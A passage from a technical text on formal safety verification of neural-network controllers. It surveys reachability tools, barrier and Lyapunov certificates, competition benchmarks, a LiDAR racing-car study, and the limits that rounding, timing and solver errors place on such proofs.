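The attempt failed for starts between −0.6 and −0.59, and a run from −0.6 was a real failure, with a reward of 88. The car must still have reached the top to earn that much, but a total penalty of 12 means that it took at least 120 steps. The conventional test could easily miss this, because it averages over all starting positions and the interval contains only a twentieth of them. Ivanov and colleagues suggest retraining the network on more starts from this interval. Some other starts in the interval may still earn 90,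 because the single counterexample covers only −0.6.

The car moves in discrete steps, so the only differential equations in Verisig's model are the artificial ones that replace the sigmoids. If the modeller wrote the network as a term instead, the formula would contain no flows, and dReal could attempt it without an integrator.

In the second study, a quadrotor follows a planned path made of straight segments. The model has six variables, for its position and velocity relative to the plan. A network with two hidden layers of 20 tanh neurons chooses among eight actions by setting pitch, roll and thrust each to a high or a low value. Ivanov and colleagues wanted to show that the quadrotor stays within 0.32 metres of the plan in every coordinate, close enough to avoid the obstacles. It could start up to 5 centimetres from the plan in each horizontal direction. They split this square of starting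 positions into 16 boxes, and Flow* verified all of them, in 647 to 3,534 seconds each and 7.5 hours in total.

They attribute the longer times to the discrete choice of action rather than to the larger number of variables. If an enclosure contains states for which the network would choose different actions, the tool has to follow each choice separately. With eight actions and 30 steps, there are up to 8³⁰, or about 10²⁷, possible action sequences. Most of these never arise, but their number can grow exponentially with the number of steps, as the number of mode sequences can in dReach.

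Ivanov and colleagues also tested larger networks without the plant. They trained Mountain Car networks with two to ten layers of 16 to 128 neurons, and compared Verisig with mixed-integer linear programming, optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. That method replaced each sigmoid with about 100 straight pieces and used a binary variable for each piece. It was faster on small networks and on those with few layers, but its running time grew exponentially with the number of layers, whereas Verisig's grew linearly. Verisig was slower on small networks like the two controllers verified in the loop, but mixed-integer linear programming could not have included the plant.

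### Barrier certificates checked with dReal

*Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, by Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues, dates from the same year as Verisig. Both groups describe their work as the first to verify a closed loop with a neural controller. Tuncali and colleagues assume continuous feedback and write the closed loop as dx/dt = f(x). A barrier certificate for this equation is a differentiable function B that meets three conditions:

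- B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state x.
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x.
- Wherever B(x) = 0, B decreases along the motion, that is, ∇B(x) · f(x) < 0.

The last condition prevents trajectories from crossing the surface B = 0 from below. The conditions do not depend on time, so the system is safe for all time.

The one-neuron controller from the previous section, with dx/dt = −3 tanh(x), is a simple example. The function B(x) = x² − 0.25 meets all three conditions. It is negative for all initial states (|x| ≤ 0.1) and positive for all unsafe ones (|x| ≥ 1), and its time derivative is about −1.39 at x = ±0.5, where B is zero.

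dReal checks a condition by searching for a state that violates it. The formula contains the state variables at a single moment and the network as an ordinary expression, with no flows, jumps or unrolling, so the check doesn't require the differential-equation support that dReal4 seems to lack.

The difficult part is finding B. Tuncali and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Simulate the closed loop from random starting states.
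2. Use linear programming to find a quadratic function W that is positive and decreases along the simulated trajectories.
3. Ask dReal whether W fails to decrease at a rate of more than 0.000001 anywhere between the initial set and the unsafe set. If dReal returns such a state, simulate from there, add the result to the data and go back to step 2.
4. If dReal returns "unsat", choose a level ℓ for which the ellipse W ≤ ℓ contains the initial set and avoids the unsafe set. Confirm both properties with dReal. The barrier certificate is B = W − ℓ.

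Delta can delay this procedure but cannot invalidate the final proof, which consists entirely of exact "unsat" answers. A false alarm in step 3 only leads to another round of simulation. With δ = 0.001, however, dReal is guaranteed to return "unsat" only if W decreases at a rate of more than 0.001001 throughout the region. Leaving the initial set out of the search helps, because that set surrounds the state where the car should settle. W stops decreasing at that state, so including it would make "delta-sat" a correct answer for every delta.

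The case study concerns a car that moves at a constant speed V and follows a straight line. Its state consists of its distance d from the line and its angle error θ, and the network controls the turning rate u. The equations reduce to dd/dt = V sin θ and dθ/dt = −u. The car starts within 1 unit of the line and π/16 of the right direction. It is unsafe if it strays more than 5 units from the line or if its angle error comes close to π/2 or exceeds it. The network has one hidden layer of tanh neurons. The table shows averages over 30 runs:

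| Neurons | Time per dReal query in step 3 | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.25 s | 55 s |
| 100 | 4.1 s | 35 s |
| 300 | 380 s | 746 s |
| 500 | 379 s | 643 s |
| 700 | 19 s | 76 s |
| 1,000 | 50 s | 153 s |

The proof for the largest network took less than three minutes, even though it covers all time and the network has far more neurons than either of Verisig's controllers. But the plant is much simpler, and dReal only needs to split the ranges of d and θ, however many neurons the network has. The times vary erratically across network sizes, which Tuncali and colleagues attribute to dReal's search heuristics. Each size is also a separately trained network, so some of the functions may be harder to bound than others.

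The proof does not cover a sampled controller, although the simulations used to train the network ran in discrete steps. Tuncali and colleagues also assume that the deployed network has the same weights and activation functions as those in the formula.

### Training a network to fit a barrier

Deshmukh, Kapinski and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Neural Network Controllers for Dynamical Systems with Safety Guarantees*, reverse the procedure. They choose the barrier function first, then train a network with a penalty for motion that would cross the barrier. After each round of training, dReal searches the surface B = 0 for a state where B does not decrease fast enough. If dReal returns a small box, they add its centre to the starting states for the next round. Training stops when dReal returns "unsat".

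Not every barrier function allows a solution. Deshmukh and colleagues give the example dx₁/dt = x₁ + u, dx₂/dt = x₂ with B = x₁² + x₂² − 1. At the point (0, 1), B grows at a rate of 2 whatever the controller does, because u acts only on x₁. The analyst must therefore check beforehand that some control action can keep the state inside the barrier, and dReal can help with this too.

The method succeeded on three models:

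| Model | State variables | Hidden layers | dReal | Training | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 2 | One of 10 tanh neurons | 7.6 s | 2.7 s | 2 |
| Car | 2 | Three of 5 tanh neurons | 13.4 s | 8.9 s | 4 |
| Academic example | 3 | One of 10 piecewise linear neurons | 307 s | 1,152 s | 37 |
| Academic example | 3 | Two of 5 tanh neurons | 192 s | 1,553 s | 47 |
| Bicycle | 3 | Two of 10 tanh neurons | 699 s | 175 s | 35 |

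The method failed on a model of a pole balanced on a moving cart, which has four state variables. Deshmukh and colleagues identify dReal as the bottleneck and say that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The table only partly supports this. If its times are totals, training took several times longer than dReal on the academic example, and much of the increase in time over the car example comes from the larger number of rounds.

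The bicycle result needs correction before anyone relies on it. The tilt, its rate of change and the handlebar angle must all stay within π/3, or about 1.05. But the printed barrier function gives B ≈ −0.04 when the handlebar angle is 1.3 and the other two variables are zero. This state is unsafe but lies inside the barrier, which violates the second condition. Either the matrix or the limit may be a misprint. The training loop could not have detected the problem, because it checks only the condition on the surface B = 0 and assumes the other two conditions hold.

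### From continuous feedback to control periods

For systems that move in discrete steps, Deshmukh and colleagues replace the condition on the derivative with the requirement that if B(x) ≤ 0 now, B is also at most zero after the next step. For the one-neuron controller, whether this holds depends on the control period. With a period of 0.1, a state between −0.5 and 0.5 stays in that range, so B(x) = x² − 0.25 still proves safety. With a period of 1, the controller sends x from 0.5 to about −0.89, which violates the requirement.

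For a nonlinear plant, the test needs the state at the end of a control period, so the solver has to handle differential equations again. But it only has to do so for one period, for the same reason that checking a single beat can be enough for a pacemaker. In dReach, the initial set would be the candidate safe set, and the goal condition would be that the state is outside that set at the end of the period. A separate query would have to show that the state cannot become unsafe during the period.

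*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) separates the proof about the plant from the check of the network. The analyst first proves, in a logic for hybrid systems, that certain control actions keep the plant within an invariant set of states until the next decision. A solver then looks for a state in this set where the network chooses any other action. If the solver returns "unsat", the loop is safe for any number of decisions, by induction. The solver's query contains the network but not the plant's differential equations. Only an "unsat" answer counts as proof, so a delta-complete solver such as dReal could in principle be used here.

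### Lyapunov functions and faster bounds

Barrier certificates show that a system avoids unsafe states. Control engineers use a Lyapunov function V to show that it also settles at a target state. V is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and decreases along every trajectory. It can be a neural network trained together with the controller. The 2021 tutorial *Neural Network Verification in Control* cites a study that verified the stability of neural feedback loops with interval constraint programming, the kind of search dReal uses.

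More recent work often replaces the SMT solver with a tool designed for neural networks. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to check Lyapunov and barrier conditions with the verifier α,β-CROWN. Like dReal, α,β-CROWN divides a box of states into smaller ones until it can decide each of them. However, it bounds each function from below and above by linear functions of the state, whereas dReal's interval arithmetic keeps only a lower and an upper number for each quantity.

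The one-neuron controller with a period of 0.1 shows the advantage of linear bounds over interval arithmetic. Each step takes x to x − 0.3 tanh(x). For x between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of x as independent, so it bounds the next value only between −0.23 and 1 and cannot show that x shrinks. But tanh(x) lies between 0.76x and x on this interval, so the next value lies between 0.70x and 0.78x. This single pair of linear bounds proves that x shrinks by at least 22 per cent from every starting point in the interval.

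α,β-CROWN also runs on graphics processors, which can bound tens of thousands of boxes at once. Li and colleagues claim that it can handle many of the problems dReal can and scales much better. They develop the tool themselves, so this is not an independent assessment, but the failure on the four-variable cart-pole shows why control researchers wanted an alternative. α,β-CROWN does not promise an answer as a delta-complete solver does. If it runs out of time, it returns "unknown".

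The check also needs a tolerance near the target, where V stops decreasing. Li and colleagues, in their introductory example, require that V(next state) − V(state) be less than a small positive ε. Unlike delta, which never weakens a claim that dReal proves, this tolerance loosens the claim itself, so a successful check shows only that V never rises by ε or more in one step.

The sample program in the tutorial avoids most of this problem with a stricter condition, V(next state) < 0.9V(state) + 0.000001. If the state stays in the region that the program checks, V must eventually fall to about 0.00001 or less. The state may not stay there, because the verifier accepts only boxes of states and a trajectory can leave a box even while V decreases. Li and colleagues therefore choose a level ρ and check that, at every state in the box, either V exceeds ρ or V decreases. If the set V ≤ ρ lies inside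 the box, trajectories that start in the set can never leave it.

### Current tools in competition

The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* on neural network control systems (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents results for CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach on 12 benchmarks. All four tools compute reachable sets rather than solve delta-weakened formulas. CROWN-Reach combines the linear bounds of α,β-CROWN for the network with Flow* for the plant. Verisig and NNV, another reachability tool, took part in earlier years but not in 2026.

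The table gives the time each tool needed to verify some of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Plant variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Cart on a spring, sigmoid network | 4 | 4.7 s | 7.1 s | 0.1 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" network | 4 | unknown | 67 s | 825 s |
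| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 s | 3,466 s | unknown |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 412 s | 135 s | not verified |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | unknown | no result | unknown |

The organisers ran all the tools on the same hardware, so these times are easy to compare, unlike those in the category for nonlinear systems without networks. Sasaki and colleagues do not rank the tools, but CORA and CROWN-Reach decided the most cases, 21 each, counting both proofs and counterexamples. JuliaReach decided 15 and was often the fastest on the easier ones. The outcomes were essentially the same as in the 2025 edition, which used the same benchmarks, but JuliaReach became considerably faster, with its time for the double pendulum falling from 40 minutes to 14.

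The quadrotor is much harder to verify than the one in the Verisig study. It has 12 variables, and its controller is a network with three hidden layers of 64 sigmoid neurons. The quadrotor has to reach a given altitude within 5 seconds and stay near it. Six of the variables can start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. CROWN-Reach divided this set into 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach succeeded only when its developers reduced the starting ranges to between −0.004 and 0.004.

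In the navigation benchmark, a robot has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal. The benchmark includes two networks of the same size, one trained in the usual way and the other trained on whole sets of states to make it less sensitive to small changes. CORA verified the second network about 180 times faster. In the double-pendulum benchmark, the "more robust" network violates its requirement and the "less robust" one meets its own, but these results are harder to compare because the two requirements set different limits.

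To support their counterexamples, CORA and JuliaReach pick a starting point whose simulated run violates the requirement, then compute a guaranteed enclosure of that run. An analyst should do the same after a "delta-unsafe" answer. CROWN-Reach supports its counterexamples with simulation alone.

Immrax reported only six results, all of them for continuous feedback instead of the periodic updates that the benchmarks specify. For a single pendulum, this reverses the outcome. The other three tools proved that the periodically updated controller brings the pendulum into the required range within half a second, but with continuous feedback a simulated run misses it. This is the opposite of the one-neuron example, where only the slow updates were unsafe. (For attitude control, the report's table lists immrax's result as a violation, while its text describes the system as verified.)

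In the aircraft collision benchmark, the network advises a pilot, who may respond with any of several accelerations, but each result covers only one fixed way of choosing among them. For an initial vertical speed of −22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach verified the system for a pilot who always takes the middle option, but found a violation for one who always takes the option that brings the aircraft closest together.

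Two benchmarks remain largely unsolved. One is a cart-pole, the kind of system on which the dReal-based training failed in 2020. Its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so the 10-second requirement covers 500 decisions. Only CORA verified this benchmark, and only after its developers reduced each starting range to 40 per cent of its original width.

The other is spacecraft docking, where the speed limit depends on the distance to the target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear requirement, but the margin is also very small. In the worst starting state, the spacecraft moves at 0.396 and the limit is 0.403, so an enclosure that is 2 per cent too wide at the start overlaps the unsafe set. JuliaReach verified the benchmark after its developers halved the range of starting velocities, which lowered the highest starting speed to 0.198.

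## What a bounded safety result says about a learned controller

A safety proof for a neural controller concerns a mathematical model of the controller and its surroundings. If dReach returned "safe" for such a model, the answer would support exactly this claim:

*Every trajectory of this automaton that starts in the initial set, makes at most k jumps, spends at most M time units in each mode and stays within the declared domains avoids the unsafe set.*

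"This automaton" includes the network's weights, the plant's equations, the sensors and the control period. Delta plays no part in the claim. A flowpipe tool that succeeds proves a claim of the same form, usually with a limit on total time. The claim can be vacuous, and even when it is not, each part of it leaves something out:

| Part of the claim | What it leaves out | Further check |
|---|---|---|
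| This network, in exact arithmetic | Rounding in the deployed program, later retraining | Add a bounded error to the output; repeat the proof after every change of weights |
| These equations and sensors | Wear, wind, faulty measurements | Give uncertain constants a range; add sensor faults to the model |
| This control period | Late or irregular updates, computing delays | Give the period a range; add the delay as a second jump |
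| These initial states | Starts outside the set, for example after a push | Enlarge the set |
| This unsafe set | Dangers that nobody wrote down | Review the requirements; run a query for each new danger |
| At most k jumps and M time units per mode | Everything that happens later | Prove that the system returns to its initial set or never leaves a safe one |
| These domains | Trajectories that leave them | Ask whether any variable comes close to its limit |

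### From a few periods to all time

This example reuses the one-neuron controller u = −3 tanh(x) and the plant dx/dt = u, now with a control period of 0.7. The state x starts between −0.1 and 0.1, and |x| ≥ 0.25 is unsafe. The controller overshoots slightly, so x changes sign every period and moves a little further from zero. From a start of 0.1, its distance from zero is 0.142 after four periods, 0.194 after eight, 0.238 after eleven and 0.252 after twelve. A run with ten jumps has eleven periods, so "safe" is a correct answer for k = 10, and the only correct answer if delta is small enough, but for k = 11 the system is unsafe.

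As in the pacemaker example, a bounded proof extends to all time if every trajectory from the initial set stays safe and returns to that set after some number of periods. With a control period of 0.1, this happens after one period. With a control period of 0.7, the trajectories leave the initial set and do not return to it permanently, so the analyst needs a larger set that the trajectories never leave.

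Suppose that only |x| ≥ 0.5 is unsafe. If |x| is at most 0.45 at the start of a period, it is at most 0.436 at the end. One query can prove that |x| ends the period below 0.45. The initial set is |x| ≤ 0.45 with u = −3 tanh(x), the goal is |x| ≥ 0.45 at the end of the period, and k is 0, so the proof needs only one flow. With δ = 0.001, "safe" is the only correct answer. Since x moves in a straight line during each period, it follows by induction that x stays within 0.45 of zero forever.

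Finding such a set is the hard part. A barrier certificate describes one with a formula. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues mention methods that divide the state space into finitely many cells and use time-bounded reachability to find which cells each cell can lead to. An algorithm can then discard the unsafe cells and keep discarding any cell that can lead to a discarded one. When there are no more cells to discard, no trajectory can leave the set of cells that remain.

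*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) proves that a car driven by a neural controller on a highway avoids collisions on trips of any length. The proof allows reaction time and braking force to vary, but covers only a single lane, with other cars ahead or behind.

### What theory offers beyond fixed bounds

Two results from 2026 remove the limit on the number of steps for systems that tolerate small disturbances. Abou El Wafa and Platzer's completeness theorem guarantees that every true reachability claim of the right form has a proof. The theorem relies on a compactness argument. Suppose the system eventually enters an open target from every start in a closed, bounded set. Each start needs some finite number of repetitions, and the same number works for all starts close enough to it. Finitely many such neighbourhoods cover the set,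 so one number is large enough for every start. A proof search can find this number, so the analyst does not have to choose k, but the search may never end if the claim is false.

The theorem does not extend to safety over an unlimited loop. If a program starts at x = 0 and repeatedly adds 1, x takes every natural number as a value. Proving such a loop safe can therefore require proving that every natural number has some property, and no proof system can prove every true statement of this kind. Abou El Wafa and Platzer name safety as a direction for future work.

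The theorem covers safety claims about programs without loops whose flows are bounded. A run of k control periods, written out in sequence, is such a program. Verisig's polynomial equations for the sigmoid also fit, including the guard t = 1, because the logic excludes equality tests only from the programs in reachability claims. In theory, a true bounded safety claim about a sigmoid network and a polynomial plant therefore has an exact proof, with no delta, if the weights are rational and the safe condition is a strict inequality. KeYmaera X does not yet have an automatic search for such proofs.

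*PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems* (Blanc, 2026) considers systems for which an algorithm can decide whether one point can reach another, with no limit on the number of steps. In a perturbed run, each step may be off by up to ε. A system is robust if, whenever perturbed runs can get from one point to another for every positive ε, a run without errors can too. A system whose state never changes is not robust, because tiny errors can add up and carry it anywhere.

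Reachability is decidable for robust discrete-time systems. It is PSPACE-complete under further conditions, mainly that errors of size 2^(−q(n)) do not change the answer, where q is a polynomial and n is the size of the description of the start and target points. Earlier work had shown that the problem is in PSPACE, and Blanc shows that it is PSPACE-hard.

Blanc's definition of robustness is strict, and a loop that does what an engineer would want can fail it. With a control period of 0.1, the one-neuron controller brings x ever closer to zero but never reaches it. For every positive ε, however, a perturbed run gets within ε of zero, which counts as reaching it, so the loop is not robust.

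### A verified controller on a real car

None of these theorems covers the step from the model to the physical system. *Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) examined that step with a small racing car that drives through hallways with right-angled turns. The car measures its distance from the walls with LiDAR, a laser sensor that sends out a fan of rays. A network with two hidden layers of 64 or 128 tanh neurons receives these distances ten times per second and sets the steering angle. The throttle is constant, which gives a top speed of about 2.4 metres per second.

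Ivanov and colleagues used Verisig to check that the car never comes within 0.3 metres of a wall. The car starts anywhere in a strip 20 centimetres wide and drives for 7 seconds, long enough to take one turn. They trained twelve networks that use 21 rays, six with the reinforcement learning algorithm DDPG and six with another, TD3, and verified seven. They had to divide the strip into 40 or 100 pieces, and going by the published averages, each verified network took between 42 and 115 hours of computing time.

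They then let each network drive the real car ten times in a hallway with the same dimensions. The hallway had reflective surfaces. When one of these deflects a ray, the sensor reports that there is no obstacle in that direction. In a first series of runs, Ivanov and colleagues covered most of these surfaces. In a second series, they left the hallway as it was. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall:

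| Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, hallway unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Verified, TD3 (5) | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Verified, DDPG (2) | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Not verified, TD3 (1) | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Not verified, DDPG (4) | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |

The verified networks crashed in 6 of 70 runs in the covered hallway and in 23 of 70 in the unchanged one, where one network crashed in all ten of its runs. Ivanov and colleagues attribute the crashes to faulty LiDAR readings, some of which occurred even with the surfaces covered. When they simulated the car with five rays missing near the turn, the network that had crashed in all ten real runs was safe only 24 per cent of the time, while two TD3 networks were safe 75 and 83 per cent of the time.

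In the covered hallway, networks without a proof had 45 safe runs out of 50, about the same rate as the 64 out of 70 for networks with one. These figures do not support Ivanov and colleagues' conclusion that verification correlates strongly with safe behaviour when there are no reflections. In the unchanged hallway, the choice of training algorithm predicted crashes far better than whether a network had a proof. The results do suggest that the sensor model is fairly accurate without reflections.

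The obvious next check is to add missing rays to the model, but if any five of the 21 rays can be missing, there are 20,349 combinations at every control step, and a 7-second run has 70 steps. Ivanov and colleagues also tried and failed to train a network that copes with missing rays.

### Rounding

The proof treats the network as a function of real numbers, but the deployed program rounds after almost every operation. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that this difference can invalidate a verifier's result. They tested MIPVerify, which checks whether any small change to an image can alter the label an image classifier gives it. They darkened each image until MIPVerify could only just certify it, used the verifier to find the most dangerous permitted change, and then added random changes of about 0.0000002 to the pixels.

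Jia and Rinard tried 64 images on five implementations of the same network operations. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that MIPVerify had ruled out. The implementation with the largest rounding errors accounted for 32 of them. Jia and Rinard deliberately looked for borderline cases, so these results don't measure the failure rate for ordinary images. MIPVerify also rounds its own calculations without accounting for the error, which may have contributed to the failures.

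Careful rounding in the verifier accounts only for the verifier's own rounding errors. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that even an exact verifier checks the ideal network instead of the deployed one, whose output can depend on the order of additions. In single precision, for example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, but 1 if the computer subtracts 2²⁴ before adding 1. Szász and colleagues built networks that use such differences to detect the hardware they run on and change their behaviour. This matters most when the network comes from someone the user does not trust.

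For an ordinary controller, the analyst can include rounding in the model. The reset u′ = −3 tanh(x) becomes |u′ + 3 tanh(x)| ≤ η, where η is a proven bound on the rounding error. This makes the jump nondeterministic but leaves the flow deterministic, so it avoids dReach's difficulty with invariants. In the example with a period of 0.7, an error of η moves x by at most 0.7η per period, and the proof for all time still holds if η is below 0.02.

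Whether a controller meets such a limit depends on its number format. For a cruise controller, *Precision Switching Schedule for Efficient Control Implementations* (2026) gives error bounds of 0.0000174 with 32-bit numbers and 0.146 with 16-bit numbers. In the one-neuron example, an error of the first size would be harmless, but repeated errors of the second size could drive x to about 0.65, well into the unsafe set. The tool that computed these bounds requires ranges for the variables, which came partly from simulations here, though a proven invariant set would provide guaranteed ranges.

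Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, account for finite precision in safety proofs that hold for all time. They model safety as a game in which one player chooses the control actions and the other disturbs the sensing, computation and actuators. Fixed-point arithmetic is another option, since its rounding errors are easier to bound. For linear plants, *Automated formal synthesis of provably safe digital controllers for continuous plants* describes a method that accounts for the controller's finite precision while constructing it.

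### Timing

Proofs for sampled controllers usually assume that all control periods are exactly equal, as *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) does. In the one-neuron example, lengthening the period from 0.7 to 0.75 makes x swing between about −0.62 and 0.62, so a loop that was safe for all time becomes unsafe.

A computing delay can have the opposite effect. If each new output takes effect 0.05 time units late, with the period still 0.7, small deviations shrink and x settles at zero. An analyst therefore cannot assume that ignoring a delay is cautious, or that including the longest possible delay covers the shorter ones. The guard has to allow every possible switching time, for instance any clock value from 0.68 to 0.72.

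### Errors in the solver

A solver can also be wrong about the model itself. Jia and Rinard cite reports of incorrect results from MIPVerify and from Reluplex, an SMT solver for neural networks. Both use ordinary floating-point arithmetic. dReal's outward rounding guards against rounding errors, but not against programming mistakes.

Simulating from the witness is often enough to check a "delta-sat" answer. An "unsat" answer is harder to check because every part of the initial box must be confirmed free of solutions. A solver can make this possible by recording each split and each discarded piece, with the constraint that ruled it out. A small separate program can then re-evaluate these constraints without repeating the search. For a flow, the program also has to check the enclosures, but checking an enclosure is much simpler than finding one.

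A theorem prover such as KeYmaera X builds its proofs from individual rules, which another program can check one by one. The proof search that Abou El Wafa and Platzer describe would also produce such a proof, but the proof's final steps are questions of real arithmetic, and it relies on a separate procedure to answer them. Running the same model through a second tool with independent code, such as CORA, takes less effort and also guards against errors, though it cannot reveal a mistake in the model.

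Solver errors appear to be the smaller danger in the published evidence. Jia and Rinard needed inputs tuned to the last decimal places to exploit such errors, whereas the racing car crashed in an ordinary hallway.

### How much to rely on such proofs

The main argument for these proofs is that they cover every state in a continuous set, while testing covers only the states someone tries and can miss failures like the one in Mountain Car. Building the model can also expose mistakes before any proof succeeds. Prebet and colleagues found that the written specification of their highway problem did not match its simulator. After trying to repair the mismatches, they found many counterexamples that pointed to problems in the training environment.

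The most common objection is that the networks are small. In the racing-car study, Verisig could handle about 250 neurons and 41 LiDAR rays, whereas a full scan has 1,081. A faster network verifier, such as the α,β-CROWN of Li and colleagues, would not have sped this up much, because analyzing the network took only about a tenth of the verification time. Most of the rest went into working out which wall each ray could hit.

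A second objection is that the plant's equations must be known. The analyst can give uncertain constants a range, but that does not help if the form of the equations is wrong. A monitor can compare the real motion with the model while the system runs and switch to a backup controller if they disagree. Prebet and colleagues base such monitors on their proof. Monitoring depends on reliable measurements, which the racing car did not have.

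Cameras are even harder to model, because a proof needs a function that gives the image for every state of the system. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues applied their method to a vision-based controller and found a region that looked promising for verification, but also queries that current network verifiers had difficulty solving. Even a successful proof would cover only the modelled images. LiDAR distances are much easier to model than camera images, yet reflections still made the LiDAR model wrong.

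One response is to prove that the controller is safe whenever the estimated position is within some distance of the true one, then measure how often the camera software achieves this accuracy. The measurement is statistical, so the overall result is a probability, and it is useful only if large errors are rare. They were not rare in the unchanged hallway, because a deflected ray could make a wall one metre away look at least five metres away.
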